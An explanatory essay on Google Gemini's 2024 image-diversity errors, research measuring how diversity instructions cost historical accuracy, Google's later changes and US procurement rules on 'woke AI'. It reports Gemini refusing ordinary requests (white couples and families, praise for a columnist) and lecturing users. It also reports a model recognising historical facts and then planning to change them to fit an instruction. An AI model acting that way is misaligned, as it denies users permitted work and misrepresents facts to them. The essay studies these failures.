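If Google had wanted fewer white people in its pictures wherever they appeared, then Gemini's pictures of soldiers applied a bad rule as intended. But Gemini still drew many white people, and Google quickly withdrew the feature, which both count against that motive. The refusals to draw white couples and families fit the motive better than the soldiers do. The best evidence against it in those cases is that some testers found Gemini also refused to draw Black people.

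### The purpose may be the problem

The test takes a rule's purpose for granted, so it can't detect a fault in that purpose. Struchiner and colleagues illustrated this with an ambulance that needs to cross Hart's park. If the rule exists to prevent accidents, that purpose is a reason to keep the ambulance out, because it might hit someone. Most people would let it through anyway, because saving a life matters more than the purpose of a park rule.

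Some critics of Gemini objected to the principle itself. They thought Google should not adjust the race of people in pictures at all, so they objected to the varied doctors too. Showing that the principle was misapplied to the soldiers does not answer them. The public is also divided on the principle. When Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to suggest and vote on principles for an AI, one proposal was that it should accept people of all races, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of DEI.

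People who support the aim can also disagree about what it requires. A set of four doctors could reflect the world's population, the user's country or the medical profession, each with a different mixture. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's example to guidance for AI, points out that a rule is much harder to interpret when it concerns an abstraction such as bias rather than an object such as a vehicle. Das's pictures of American and Australian women are an example of this kind of disagreement. The variety in them served its stated purpose, so anyone who dislikes the result has to argue about how much variety is right.

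The test is therefore limited but useful. Someone who favours diverse pictures of doctors and someone who opposes them can agree that the soldiers were a mistake, because neither has to change their view about the doctors.

### Rules are valuable because they are predictable

If a model can set a rule aside whenever it thinks its purpose doesn't apply, the developer may no longer be able to predict what the model will do. Struchiner and colleagues summarised the case for sticking to the wording, which is that it lets people decide faster and with less effort, lets those with different values plan around the same text, and may produce fewer errors overall, because judging every case on its merits is hard and people often do it badly.

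Much of this assumes that people can see the rule. Drivers can plan around a speed limit because they know it, but Gemini's users could not read the diversity instruction, and its literal application surprised them. Someone who asked for an image of a Viking could have predicted the result much better if the system had considered why the instruction existed.

Reading a rule for its purpose may not make models less consistent either. On the five rules that divided their models most, He and colleagues tried twelve methods of interpretation borrowed from law, some that kept strictly to a rule's wording and others that gave weight to its purpose. Models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. Prescribing one often reduced the disagreement, though not every method helped with every rule.

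Schauer thought that people often overstate the argument from predictability. He put more weight on power, because a rule determines who gets to decide. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour has to judge how fast a car is going, but she doesn't decide which speeds are dangerous. If her only instruction is to "ensure safe driving", she decides that too. A developer who tells a model to follow a rule's purpose gives it the same kind of power.

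Whether a model should judge case by case if a rule's purpose applies depends on the rule. A model that misjudges when to vary the people in a picture will usually produce a slightly worse picture, and users gain little by deceiving it. But users who want sexual images of real people have a strong motive to invent an innocent reason, and the model can't check their story. It is better for the model to apply a ban on such images every time, even if that blocks a few legitimate requests, than to decide each time whether the ban's purpose applies.

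## What have researchers measured about variety and accuracy?

Researchers could not test Gemini's pictures of people after Google paused the feature, but they could give other image models similar instructions and count the mistakes. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and an open model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They measured demographic factuality, or how closely the people in an image match the real make-up of the historical group depicted.

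### A test built from historical events

The DoFaiR test has 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each record names a historical event since 1700, a group that took part in it, and the races or genders in that group. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, a program retrieved Wikipedia passages about them, and GPT-4o used the passages to write the answer key. Two student volunteers checked 130 records and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

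For each record, the researchers asked for a picture of the faces of representative members of the group. They then repeated the request with each of two diversity instructions taken from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other asked the model to draw the group as if anyone could belong to it, "irrespective of their skin color or races". A face-analysis program called FairFace found the faces in each picture and assigned each face to one of seven racial groups.

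Two of the measures matter most here. Diversity divergence is the number of racial groups in the picture minus the number present in reality, with the difference divided by seven, the total number of groups checked. Accuracy on groups present is the share of those seven groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out.

Suppose a unit of German soldiers was entirely white, and the picture shows white, Black, Indian and East Asian soldiers. With seven racial groups counted, the diversity divergence is (4 − 1)/7, or 43%. The picture correctly includes white soldiers and omits three groups that were also absent from the unit, so its accuracy is (1 + 3)/7, or 57%.

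These measures can give odd results. A picture of the same unit with only Black soldiers has a divergence of zero, because it shows one group and one was present. It is wrong about two groups and right about five, so its accuracy is 71%, higher than the mixed picture's. Wan and colleagues also calculated an F-1 score, which gives more credit for including the groups that were really there and ranks the mixed picture higher. In their results for DALL-E 3 and race, the F-1 score rose and fell with accuracy, so this oddity probably didn't distort the main finding.

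### What the instructions did to DALL-E 3

The race results for DALL-E 3 were as follows.

| Request | Accuracy on groups present | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| "Irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| First instruction plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| Second instruction plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 14.4% |

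Either instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. Multiplying the divergence by seven converts it to a number of racial groups. Without an instruction, the average picture showed 1.3 more groups than were really present, and adding one raised that to about two. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely.

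The instructions increased racial variety in 54.7% of cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. In about 20% of all cases, the pictures became more varied without becoming less accurate, presumably because many of the real groups were racially mixed.

DALL-E 3 was also often wrong without a diversity instruction. Its accuracy was 64.9%, so the average picture was wrong about two or three of the seven groups. Deleting Gemini's instruction would probably have improved its historical pictures, but this result suggests that many would still have been inaccurate.

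OpenAI's prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3 may have added some variety even to the plain request. But Stable Diffusion, an open model that the researchers ran themselves, did no better without an instruction.

Image models also make historical mistakes that have nothing to do with race. In *Addressing Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation through Factual Image Retrieval*, Lim and Shim (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for the Statue of Liberty in 1890, when its copper was still brown. The model drew the blue-green statue that most photographs show.

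### How reliable are the face labels?

All the race figures depend on a program's guess about invented faces. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, another study prompted by the Gemini episode, checked FairFace against human judgement. Three people labelled 100 AI-generated pictures, and FairFace's error rate was 1.9% for gender and 19.6% for race. (The paper calls these figures accuracy, but it goes on to choose FairFace for its low error rate.)

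FairFace mislabels about one face in five, and a single wrong label can add a race to the picture. If a picture shows four white men and FairFace's errors are independent, it has about a 58% chance (1 − 0.804⁴) of mislabelling at least one of them. FairFace's errors may therefore account for some of the inaccuracy measured when DALL-E 3 was given no instruction. Comparisons between rows of the table are more reliable than any single row, because the same program labelled all the pictures.

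### Adding the facts

Wan and colleagues tried three ways to recover the lost accuracy while keeping the diversity instruction. The simplest was to have a language model think step by step before writing the image prompt. This restored accuracy on race to 64.8% with the first instruction and 62.9% with the second, close to the level of the plain request. But in some cases where this failed, the language model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, then planned how to change that to satisfy the instruction. Gemini may have done something similar in its images of the German army.

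In the second method, a language model had to state the group's real racial make-up and turn it into an instruction for the image model. Accuracy was 66.1% with one diversity instruction and 60.9% with the other. The third method, which worked best on race, gave the language model Wikipedia passages to base its answer on. These passages, labelled "retrieved facts" in the table, raised accuracy above that of the plain request. Gender accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 78.4% to 69.7% with the second diversity instruction and rising to 79.3% with retrieved facts.

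Part of that success may come from the design of the test. The researchers found the passages with the same search process they had used to write the answer key, so the model received nearly the same information that the key was based on. Even then, the average picture was wrong about two of the seven racial groups.

DoFaiR also consists entirely of historical groups, so it can't show whether a system that checks the facts would still draw a variety of doctors. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of request with DivBench, a benchmark of 60 prompts. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave race and gender open. Another 20, such as "pope", fix the gender, and the other 20, such as "samurai", fix the race.

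DivBench separately scores two errors, which are showing groups that don't belong in the pictures and leaving out groups that do. Precision is the share of depicted groups that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate groups that are depicted. If a model draws both men and women as popes, its precision on gender is one half and its recall is perfect. If it draws only men as CEOs, its precision is perfect and its recall is one half.

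Friedrich and colleagues tried several ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding gender and race at random, whatever the prompt, increased variety but also changed people whose traits the prompt had fixed. They then had a language model decide which traits each prompt left open before anything changed. Rewriting the prompt after this check gave the best precision and recall of all the methods they tried. Gemini almost certainly used prompt rewriting too, so the technique wasn't the problem. The test used only 60 prompts, and another AI model judged the pictures, but the result is consistent with how Gemini's fault arose.

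Researchers also noticed that image models did better when a word in the prompt stated the trait, as "firewoman" does, than when the word only implied it, as "pope" does. A language model can make the second kind of request easier by adding the missing fact to the prompt.

### Must variety cost accuracy?

Huang and colleagues proved that variety and accuracy do conflict when a model answers one question repeatedly. Suppose that a question has four possible racial groups as answers and only one is right. A model that is always right gives the same answer every time and shows no variety. They measured variety by entropy, scaled so that it is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. If the model is right a fraction *a* of the time, the most variety it can show is

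−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/3)] / log 4.

A model that is right 25% of the time can reach the full score of 1. The highest possible score falls to 0.90 for a model that is right 50% of the time, and to 0.31 for one that is right 90% of the time.

This limit applies to any one question, but a developer doesn't have to choose between accurate pictures of soldiers and varied pictures of doctors, because those are different questions. Huang and colleagues used one set of requests to test accuracy and another to test fairness. The accuracy requests were based on 19 American statistics, such as unemployment and life expectancy. The fairness requests described everyday situations in which a statistic about a group shouldn't determine how a model portrays an individual.

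The four image models tested did badly on accuracy. On race, they were right between 22.5% and 30.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Six language models, answering multiple-choice questions on the same statistics, were right between 39.8% and 54.6% of the time. The comparison puts the image models at a disadvantage, because they had to draw a portrait of a person "representing" something like the highest unemployment rate, and it isn't obvious what such a portrait should look like. But the gap still supports having a language model supply the facts, as Wan and Friedrich did.

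### Fairness tests that reward identical treatment

Language models have a fault similar to Gemini's. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where facts or stated values call for it. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 rewarded treating every group identically. A typical test changes the sex or race of a loan applicant and checks that the model's decision stays the same. That test is right for loans, but a model that always ignores sex will be wrong about the American military draft, which applies only to men.

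Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, occupations, American law and asylum. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four benchmarks are normative, with answers that depend on a stated value, for example that an insult does more harm when it repeats an existing stereotype.

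The researchers used two scores. DiffAware measures how often the model picks the right group on questions where the groups really differ. CtxtAware falls when the model also picks a group on questions where they don't. Suppose a model picks the right group in 700 of the 1,000 questions with a difference and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the 1,000 without one. Its DiffAware score is 700/1,000, or 0.70, and its CtxtAware score is 700/(700 + 300), also 0.70. Random guessing would give a third on each.

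Researchers tested ten models in late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's open Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma 2 model scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on two popular older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the researchers' new tests.

More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, so they were better at telling when a difference mattered. But capability had no clear relationship with DiffAware. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the result gives developers little reason to expect greater capability alone to fix the problem.

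Telling models to be fair lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. Wang and colleagues tested three of the larger models with four prompts from earlier research, such as one telling the model to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to answering that neither sex was. The questions about asylum were an exception, possibly because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups.

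Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised DiffAware, mainly on the normative questions, but generally lowered CtxtAware, because models began to report differences where there were none. Like the diversity instructions in the image tests, these prompts encouraged a behaviour without specifying when it should not apply.

In January 2025, almost a year after the pictures of soldiers, the researchers asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. It suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed, none of whom is Chinese.

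One of the normative benchmarks assumes that employers should make a greater effort to recruit underrepresented groups into well-paid jobs. Many people dispute this, so a low score there may reflect a different view rather than a mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and recommended against averaging the eight benchmarks. The descriptive results are harder to dispute, and the fairness prompts lowered most of those scores too.

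### How the fault could pass a fairness test

If a team tests its diversity instruction only on requests such as "a doctor", an instruction with no exceptions scores best, because the test contains no request where variety would be wrong. Tests that change a person's race and check that the result stays the same have a similar gap. They measure whether a system treats people alike, so a system that handles "a 1943 German soldier" exactly as it handles "a doctor" passes them.

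Even when a test includes historical requests, combining the results into one score can hide inappropriate variety. In DivBench, Adobe's Firefly was the image model most likely to add people who didn't belong. It still had the highest overall score because it was much better than the others at showing variety where it was appropriate. A team that chose a model by that score would have picked the one whose fault most resembled Gemini's. Reporting precision and recall separately would have shown the problem.

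It is unknown whether Gemini's fault got through in this way. Researchers who develop methods for adding variety have since begun to test them on cases where variety should be limited. *FairImagen* (2025), which presents one such method, includes results for historically male roles and cites press coverage of Gemini.

### What has improved in newer image models

Gemini's error now seems fairly rare in other models. Friedrich and colleagues tested nine, including DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, and all but Firefly seldom added people who didn't belong. But most of the others showed far too little variety when the prompt left race and gender open, so they avoided Gemini's mistake largely by keeping the narrow defaults that Google had tried to correct.

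These defaults also appear in historical scenes. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three open models, combining 100 ordinary activities, such as listening to music, with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. White people generally appeared more often than expected, though the gap was smaller in scenes set in the 21st century. Scenes of religion and farming were partial exceptions, with unusually many people who weren't white. One model, FLUX.1, produced too many men even in scenes of cooking.

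"Expected" is a weak standard because the comparison figures were GPT-4o's estimates rather than historical records. The prompts also named no country, and the right mixture of people for "a person farming in the 18th century" depends on where the farm is. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić reasonably described the estimates as a rough guide to large errors.

Their results for objects are firmer. An automated check found objects from the wrong period in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s. Examples included a vacuum cleaner in the 19th century and a laptop in the 1930s. People who judged a sample of the pictures agreed with the check 75% of the time.

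Historical accuracy has since become part of broader image-quality testing. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) checks whether a picture correctly shows the technology, clothing, architecture and way of life of its period. This check would catch the laptop, but it might miss soldiers who are wrong for the period if their uniforms are accurate.

*AnachroBench* (2026) tests whether models that read images can spot objects from the wrong period. When a picture contained such an object, the models recognised what was in it about as well as they otherwise did, but they were much worse at relating the objects to the historical setting. A developer who relied on such a model to check pictures before users saw them would miss some errors.

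Variety in modern scenes has improved unevenly at best. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on requests for people in various occupations. A classifier labelled 56.7% of the people white in version 1.5 and 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces from eight Western and Chinese models with the world's population and found that the racial mix differed greatly from the population's in every model.

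Results for Google's newer models differ between studies. *EmergencyBias* (2026) measured how far seven recent models departed from an even split of gender, age and skin tone in pictures of emergencies and other scenes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image came closest to an even split, with an overall score of 17.55, against 24.63 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 37.12 for the most skewed model. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the people generated by the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image were almost all white. Gemini 3.1 may be an improvement, but the two studies used different prompts and measures.

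*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures with American census figures instead. Its prompts used surnames, places and jobs as indirect cues to race. Google's Imagen 4 Fast had an average distance of 0.312 from the census, meaning that about 31 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone of a different race to match it. The best of the three models, Flux Schnell, scored almost the same, at 0.310. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20% in pictures of occupations, and it underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%.

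## What did Google change, and how do its models behave now?

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, six months after pausing it. It has since moved from a separate image model to Gemini models that generate images themselves. The faults researchers and users have found in the newer models' images of people are mostly stereotyped defaults, the problem Google originally set out to correct.

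### What Pichai promised

In the memo that Albergotti published, Sundar Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming". Evals are tests of how a model behaves, and red-teaming means trying to make it fail. Pichai gave no dates or details, so outsiders can only look for later actions that match his list.

Google published two sets of guidelines for the Gemini app. *Our approach to the Gemini app* covers how the chatbot should treat its users, and *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* covers what it should avoid producing. The first describes Gems, custom versions of the chatbot, as coming "soon". Gems were released in late August 2024, so Google probably wrote that part before then.

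There is also some evidence of new testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, a short document on the model's abilities and limits, includes an automated test for "unjustified refusals", which checks whether the model answers borderline prompts while remaining safe. Another test checks whether its refusals have an objective tone. These tests address the excessive caution that Raghavan admitted and the lectures that came with some refusals, but neither covers who appears in a picture.

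Structural changes and launch processes are much harder to check from outside. A company can reorganise its teams and add another approval stage, yet never test the finished app with a simple prompt like "a Viking", a test that would have helped in January 2024.

### The return of pictures of people

On 26 February 2024, Demis Hassabis said he hoped to have Gemini's generation of images of people back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", as NBC Boston quoted him. Google announced its return 26 weeks later, on 28 August, the date on Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Adding an exception for history to a rule should not have taken that long, so either the fault was harder to fix than Hassabis expected or Google decided to test much more before trying again.

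The new version used Imagen 3, the successor to the model behind the February pictures. Google's *New in Gemini* promised Imagen 3 to all users of the app, but Google first offered pictures of people only to paying subscribers and business customers, and only in English. In February, Google had offered the feature much more widely. A smaller group of early users would produce fewer embarrassing screenshots and give Google time to respond to complaints before the feature reached everyone.

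Google still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The ban on minors is deliberately over-inclusive. It rules out a harmless portrait of a family with young children, but it removes the need to judge which pictures of children are safe. It also applies to families of every race, unlike the refusals that users reported in February.

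Google credited the relaunch to technical improvements, "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles". It did not describe the evaluation sets or mention historical pictures, and none of its five sample prompts asked for a person. It explained only one design principle, that users stay in control and can ask for changes if the first picture is wrong. That helps someone who knows what a Viking should look like, but a child doing homework might not notice the mistake. In February, some users who did ask for a more accurate picture got a worse one.

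### What the published guidelines cover

Google says Gemini should above all serve its users well by following their instructions within certain limits, without expressing a particular opinion unless they ask for one. This guidance clearly favours drawing a white couple when someone requests one. Google also wanted Gemini to refuse less often over time and to explain any remaining refusals.

The same principle covers the request to praise Ross Douthat's columns, which Gemini had refused while praising his opponent's. In one of Google's examples, a user asks for a letter about how lower taxes can support communities, and Gemini should write it without adding the case for higher taxes.

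The guidance works less well for the question comparing Hitler with Musk's memes. If a user asks for an "opinion" without giving their own, Gemini "should respond with a range of views". Followed literally, this would produce the same evasive answer Gemini gave in February 2024.

Two of the worked examples narrow the rule, implying that Gemini should offer a range of views only where the answer is unclear. When a user asks whether North or South Dakota is better, Gemini should present different views because there is no clear answer. When a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, it should explain that the claim is false before describing some popular arguments for it. But the moon landing is a question of fact, while comparing the harm done by two people requires a moral judgment. Google gave no example of a moral question with an obvious answer, so a model that learned from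 these examples could still treat every moral question as needing several points of view.

Google listed "unusual questions" among the known problems of language models and gave the example "should you insult someone to prevent a murder?" That example closely resembles the question about Caitlyn Jenner and nuclear war, with lower stakes. Google said such scenarios are so unlikely that serious answers rarely appear in public training data.

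That comes closer to explaining the text answers than anything in Raghavan's post or Pichai's memo. It fits the Jenner question and would help explain why Musk's Grok gave nearly the same reply. But it fits the Hitler question poorly, because although few people had compared Hitler with internet memes, the training data must have contained an enormous amount about the harm he did, and Gemini mentioned the deaths in its answer.

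Neither set of guidelines deals with the images of German soldiers. The accuracy policy in Google's guidelines covers only errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, such as bad medical advice or a false disaster alert, so it doesn't cover a picture of a Black man in a 1943 German uniform. The other document distinguishes informational prompts, which call for facts, from creative ones, which call for imagination, but a prompt for "a pope" could be either.

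Google also left out of its official documents the aim of showing a range of people and the exceptions Raghavan had named for pictures. These may be in its internal instructions. But an outsider can learn more about when Gemini should vary the people in a picture from Raghavan's apology than from either official document.

### One model instead of two

In February 2024, Imagen 2 worked only from the description it received, so a historical fact missing from that description could affect the picture only if Imagen 2 had already learned it.

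Google began to replace this arrangement in December 2024, when it let testers use a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that produced images itself. It opened this version to developers on 12 March 2025 (Kampf and Brichtova, 2025, *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*). *Google unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash AI image generation model* (Kumar, 2025) contrasted this design with the usual one, in which a language model passes requests to a separate image model. 9to5Google quoted Google's claim that the new design "leverages world knowledge and enhanced reasoning to create the right image".

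Google later named these models Nano Banana. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) introduced the most advanced version, Nano Banana Pro, in November 2025 as part of a family of reasoning models that handle several kinds of media. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) described a cheaper version in June 2026, built on a Gemini language model with almost the same name. Developers can now choose among five models, and Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends Nano Banana 2.1 as the main model for everyday work.

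A combined model may handle historical requests better for two reasons. It can use what it learned from text about the German army while it draws the soldier, without needing every relevant fact in the prompt. It can also receive the user's request and the developer's instructions separately, instead of mixed in one rewritten prompt.

Developers can also let some versions, including Nano Banana 2.1, search Google before drawing. One of Google's sample prompts asks a sister model to find accurate pictures of a quetzal, a Central American bird. This resembles the use of Wikipedia passages that worked best for Wan and colleagues. But Google's sample code for a basic image request doesn't include search, so the developer has to turn it on.

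There are good reasons to doubt that the new design is enough. Imagen 2 could already handle medieval England when prompted through ImageFX, so the separate image model was probably not the main obstacle. A combined model could also recognise the facts and then plan to change them to satisfy a diversity instruction, as a language model sometimes did in Wan and colleagues' tests. Something would still have to make it put the facts ahead of the instruction.

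Google DeepMind's *How to create effective image prompts with Gemini Image* advises users to mention historical eras in their prompts "to draw from the model's deep knowledge base". But its model card for Nano Banana 2, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, warns that the model is "still limited" in its advanced use of world knowledge and in factuality.

### How the newer models draw people

The best measurements of these models concern modern scenes. The original Nano Banana drew almost only white people when Balestrio asked for "a person" or "someone". Of the seven models tested in *EmergencyBias*, Nano Banana 2 came closest to an even split of gender, age and skin tone.

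The second result may not show progress, because the test gives high scores for an even split and the app of February 2024 might also have scored well on it. Finding out whether Google has solved the 2024 problem would require testing these models with something like DivBench, which includes requests where variety is wrong.

Late in 2025, Nano Banana Pro was criticised for "white saviour" images, which show white people rescuing people of colour. This is the opposite of the fault that made Gemini notorious. A request for a picture of a charity volunteer doesn't specify the volunteer's race, so it is the kind of request for which Google once wanted variety. If the model draws a white volunteer nearly every time, it is repeating a stereotype, even though any one of the pictures could be realistic.

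Balestrio's results could mean that Google weakened its diversity instruction after 2024 and let the old defaults return. A simpler explanation is that Balestrio used Google's interface for developers, where the Gemini app's instructions may never have applied. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the instructions.

In January 2025, months after the relaunch, Gemini's casting suggestions for the last emperor of China still included unwanted variety. But that was a written answer, so it is weak evidence about the pictures.

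Google may be preparing an image model based on Gemini 4, its newest family. *Google is preparing Nano Banana 3 Pro upgrade* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported on 12 October that references in Google's code pointed to such a model. The report is not very reliable, since it also describes Nano Banana as a line of models that run on phones, while Google offers them to developers as an online service. Google's own list of image models does not include a Gemini 4 image model.

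### The executive order on "woke AI"

American law on government purchasing also refers to the pictures. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It gives three examples of AI models described as distorted by "diversity, equity, and inclusion", without naming any company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. In a third case, a model would not misgender someone to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

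All three examples match reports about Gemini from early 2024, although the list reads as if it covers several AI systems. Other chatbots also had trouble with the second request, and Grok had trouble with the third. The order's choice of pictures is also odd, because it leaves out the German soldiers, the clearest historical error, and begins with the Pope, the most debatable.

Trump said Gemini produced these pictures because it "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google did tune Gemini to vary the people in its pictures. There is much less evidence that Google ranked variety above accuracy, since a rule with no exception for history would produce the same pictures even if nobody had considered accuracy. The order also covers more than that mistake, because it counts any "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, which would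 seem to include the varied doctors as well as the soldiers.

The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

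Contracts must include these terms. If a company breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the system.

The part of the order most directly relevant to Google's failure lets a company meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If Google had published its diversity instruction in January 2024, readers could have noticed whether it lacked an exception for history before users asked Gemini for images of soldiers.

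However, the order does not fit its own leading example well. It defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", which excludes a pure image model like Imagen 2. The Office of Management and Budget, which directs how agencies carry out such orders, partly filled this gap on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies buying image tools to use the guidance for their documentation requirements "where practicable". The Nano Banana models may still meet the order's definition because they produce text as well as pictures.

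Vought required every seller of a language model to supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, help for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests that use paired political prompts. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office renews it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts. The objection to self-evaluation is serious here because a company that tested only requests for pictures of doctors could honestly report excellent results.

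Agencies were still putting the order into practice in late 2026, and not all in the same way. The Department of Energy instructed its buyers in May through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, adopted its own contract clause in the autumn after two rounds of public comment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend them at any time.

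That clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come, the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. One day later the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo that kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied template language for enforcing them, which each branch could adapt to the risks of a purchase. A company selling the same chatbot to both the GSA and the Pentagon may therefore have to promise reasonable efforts at accuracy in one contract and ideological neutrality in the other.

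## How can written guidance carry its purpose?

A contract can require a company to make its model accurate, but someone at the company still has to write the model's instructions. Google has never published the wording it used for Gemini's pictures, but a simple version might read: "Whenever a picture includes people, vary their ethnicity and gender." That sentence says what to do, but not why or which cases it was meant for. A developer who wants to keep the variety in pictures of doctors but stop the model from drawing Black Nazi soldiers could repair it in at least four ways.

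### Four repairs to one instruction

Each of these could replace the original sentence:

1. An exception list: Vary the ethnicity and gender of people in pictures, except when the user names an ethnicity or gender, or asks for a real person, a soldier in a past war, a Viking, a medieval king or an American Founding Father.
2. A condition: Vary the ethnicity and gender of people in pictures only when the request leaves them open. A request settles them if it states them, or if it names a group whose real members were mostly alike.
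3. A reason, with the case left to judgement: People all over the world use this app, and image models tend to draw the same sort of person every time. Vary the people when that would make the pictures useful to more users, and use your judgement about when it would.
4. A context check: Before changing a request, write down what it implies about the ethnicity and gender of the people in the picture. Follow whatever it implies, and vary only what it leaves open.

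A model that followed each version carefully would produce roughly these pictures.

| Instruction | "a doctor" | "a 1943 German soldier" | "a pope" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception list | Varied | White men | Varied, perhaps including a woman |
| Condition | Varied | White men | European men only |
| Reason and judgement | Varied | White men | Different on different tries |
| Context check | Varied | White men | Men, some of them not European |

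All four handle the doctor and the soldier, so they differ on harder requests. The exception list works for the soldier only because somebody thought to include soldiers. It omits American senators of the 1800s and players in the National Hockey League, and its author would probably discover each gap from a screenshot of a failed response. However, a simple program can apply much of the list, and anyone who reads it knows what it covers.

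The condition covers the senators and the hockey players without naming them. But it treats every request as either open or settled, and some are neither. For example, a street scene in Reykjavik would show only white people.

Giving the reason helps most with requests that nobody foresaw. Suppose a user wants a picture of a modern theatre company performing a play about the Founding Fathers. The exception list would forbid variety because the request mentions the Founding Fathers, although modern actors can be of any race. If the guidance explained why to vary people, the model could apply that reason here. But it might also apply the reason where it doesn't fit, since the models He and colleagues tested tended to interpret rules broadly.

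The context check makes the model draw on its existing knowledge before it adds an ethnic term. Friedrich and colleagues got their best results from this kind of step, and a developer could also supply the model with retrieved facts, as Wan and colleagues did. The extra language model query should take little compute compared with generating four pictures.

Its wording needs care, however. If the developer asks who would usually appear in a picture of a chief executive, an honest answer is "mostly men", and the app goes back to drawing the stereotype that the instruction was supposed to correct. The developer has to ask instead what the request requires, since nothing about the job requires a man. For the street in Reykjavik, though, the picture should show the usual mixture of people. A developer has to decide which kinds of request should follow real proportions, because no check can decide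 this.

A sensible instruction would combine several of these repairs. It could give the reason first, then the condition, and then require the check, with a few difficult examples instead of a long list of exceptions.

### The errors that a context check leaves

An imperfect check would still let some bad pictures through. The invented rule used earlier for the four soldiers added an ethnic term to 80% of images, and about 98% of its four-image sets contained at least one soldier of the wrong race. Suppose the developer puts a context check in front of that rule, and the check misses 5% of historical requests. The rule now affects only the requests that the check misses, so the share of sets with an error is

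0.05 × 0.983 ≈ 0.049.

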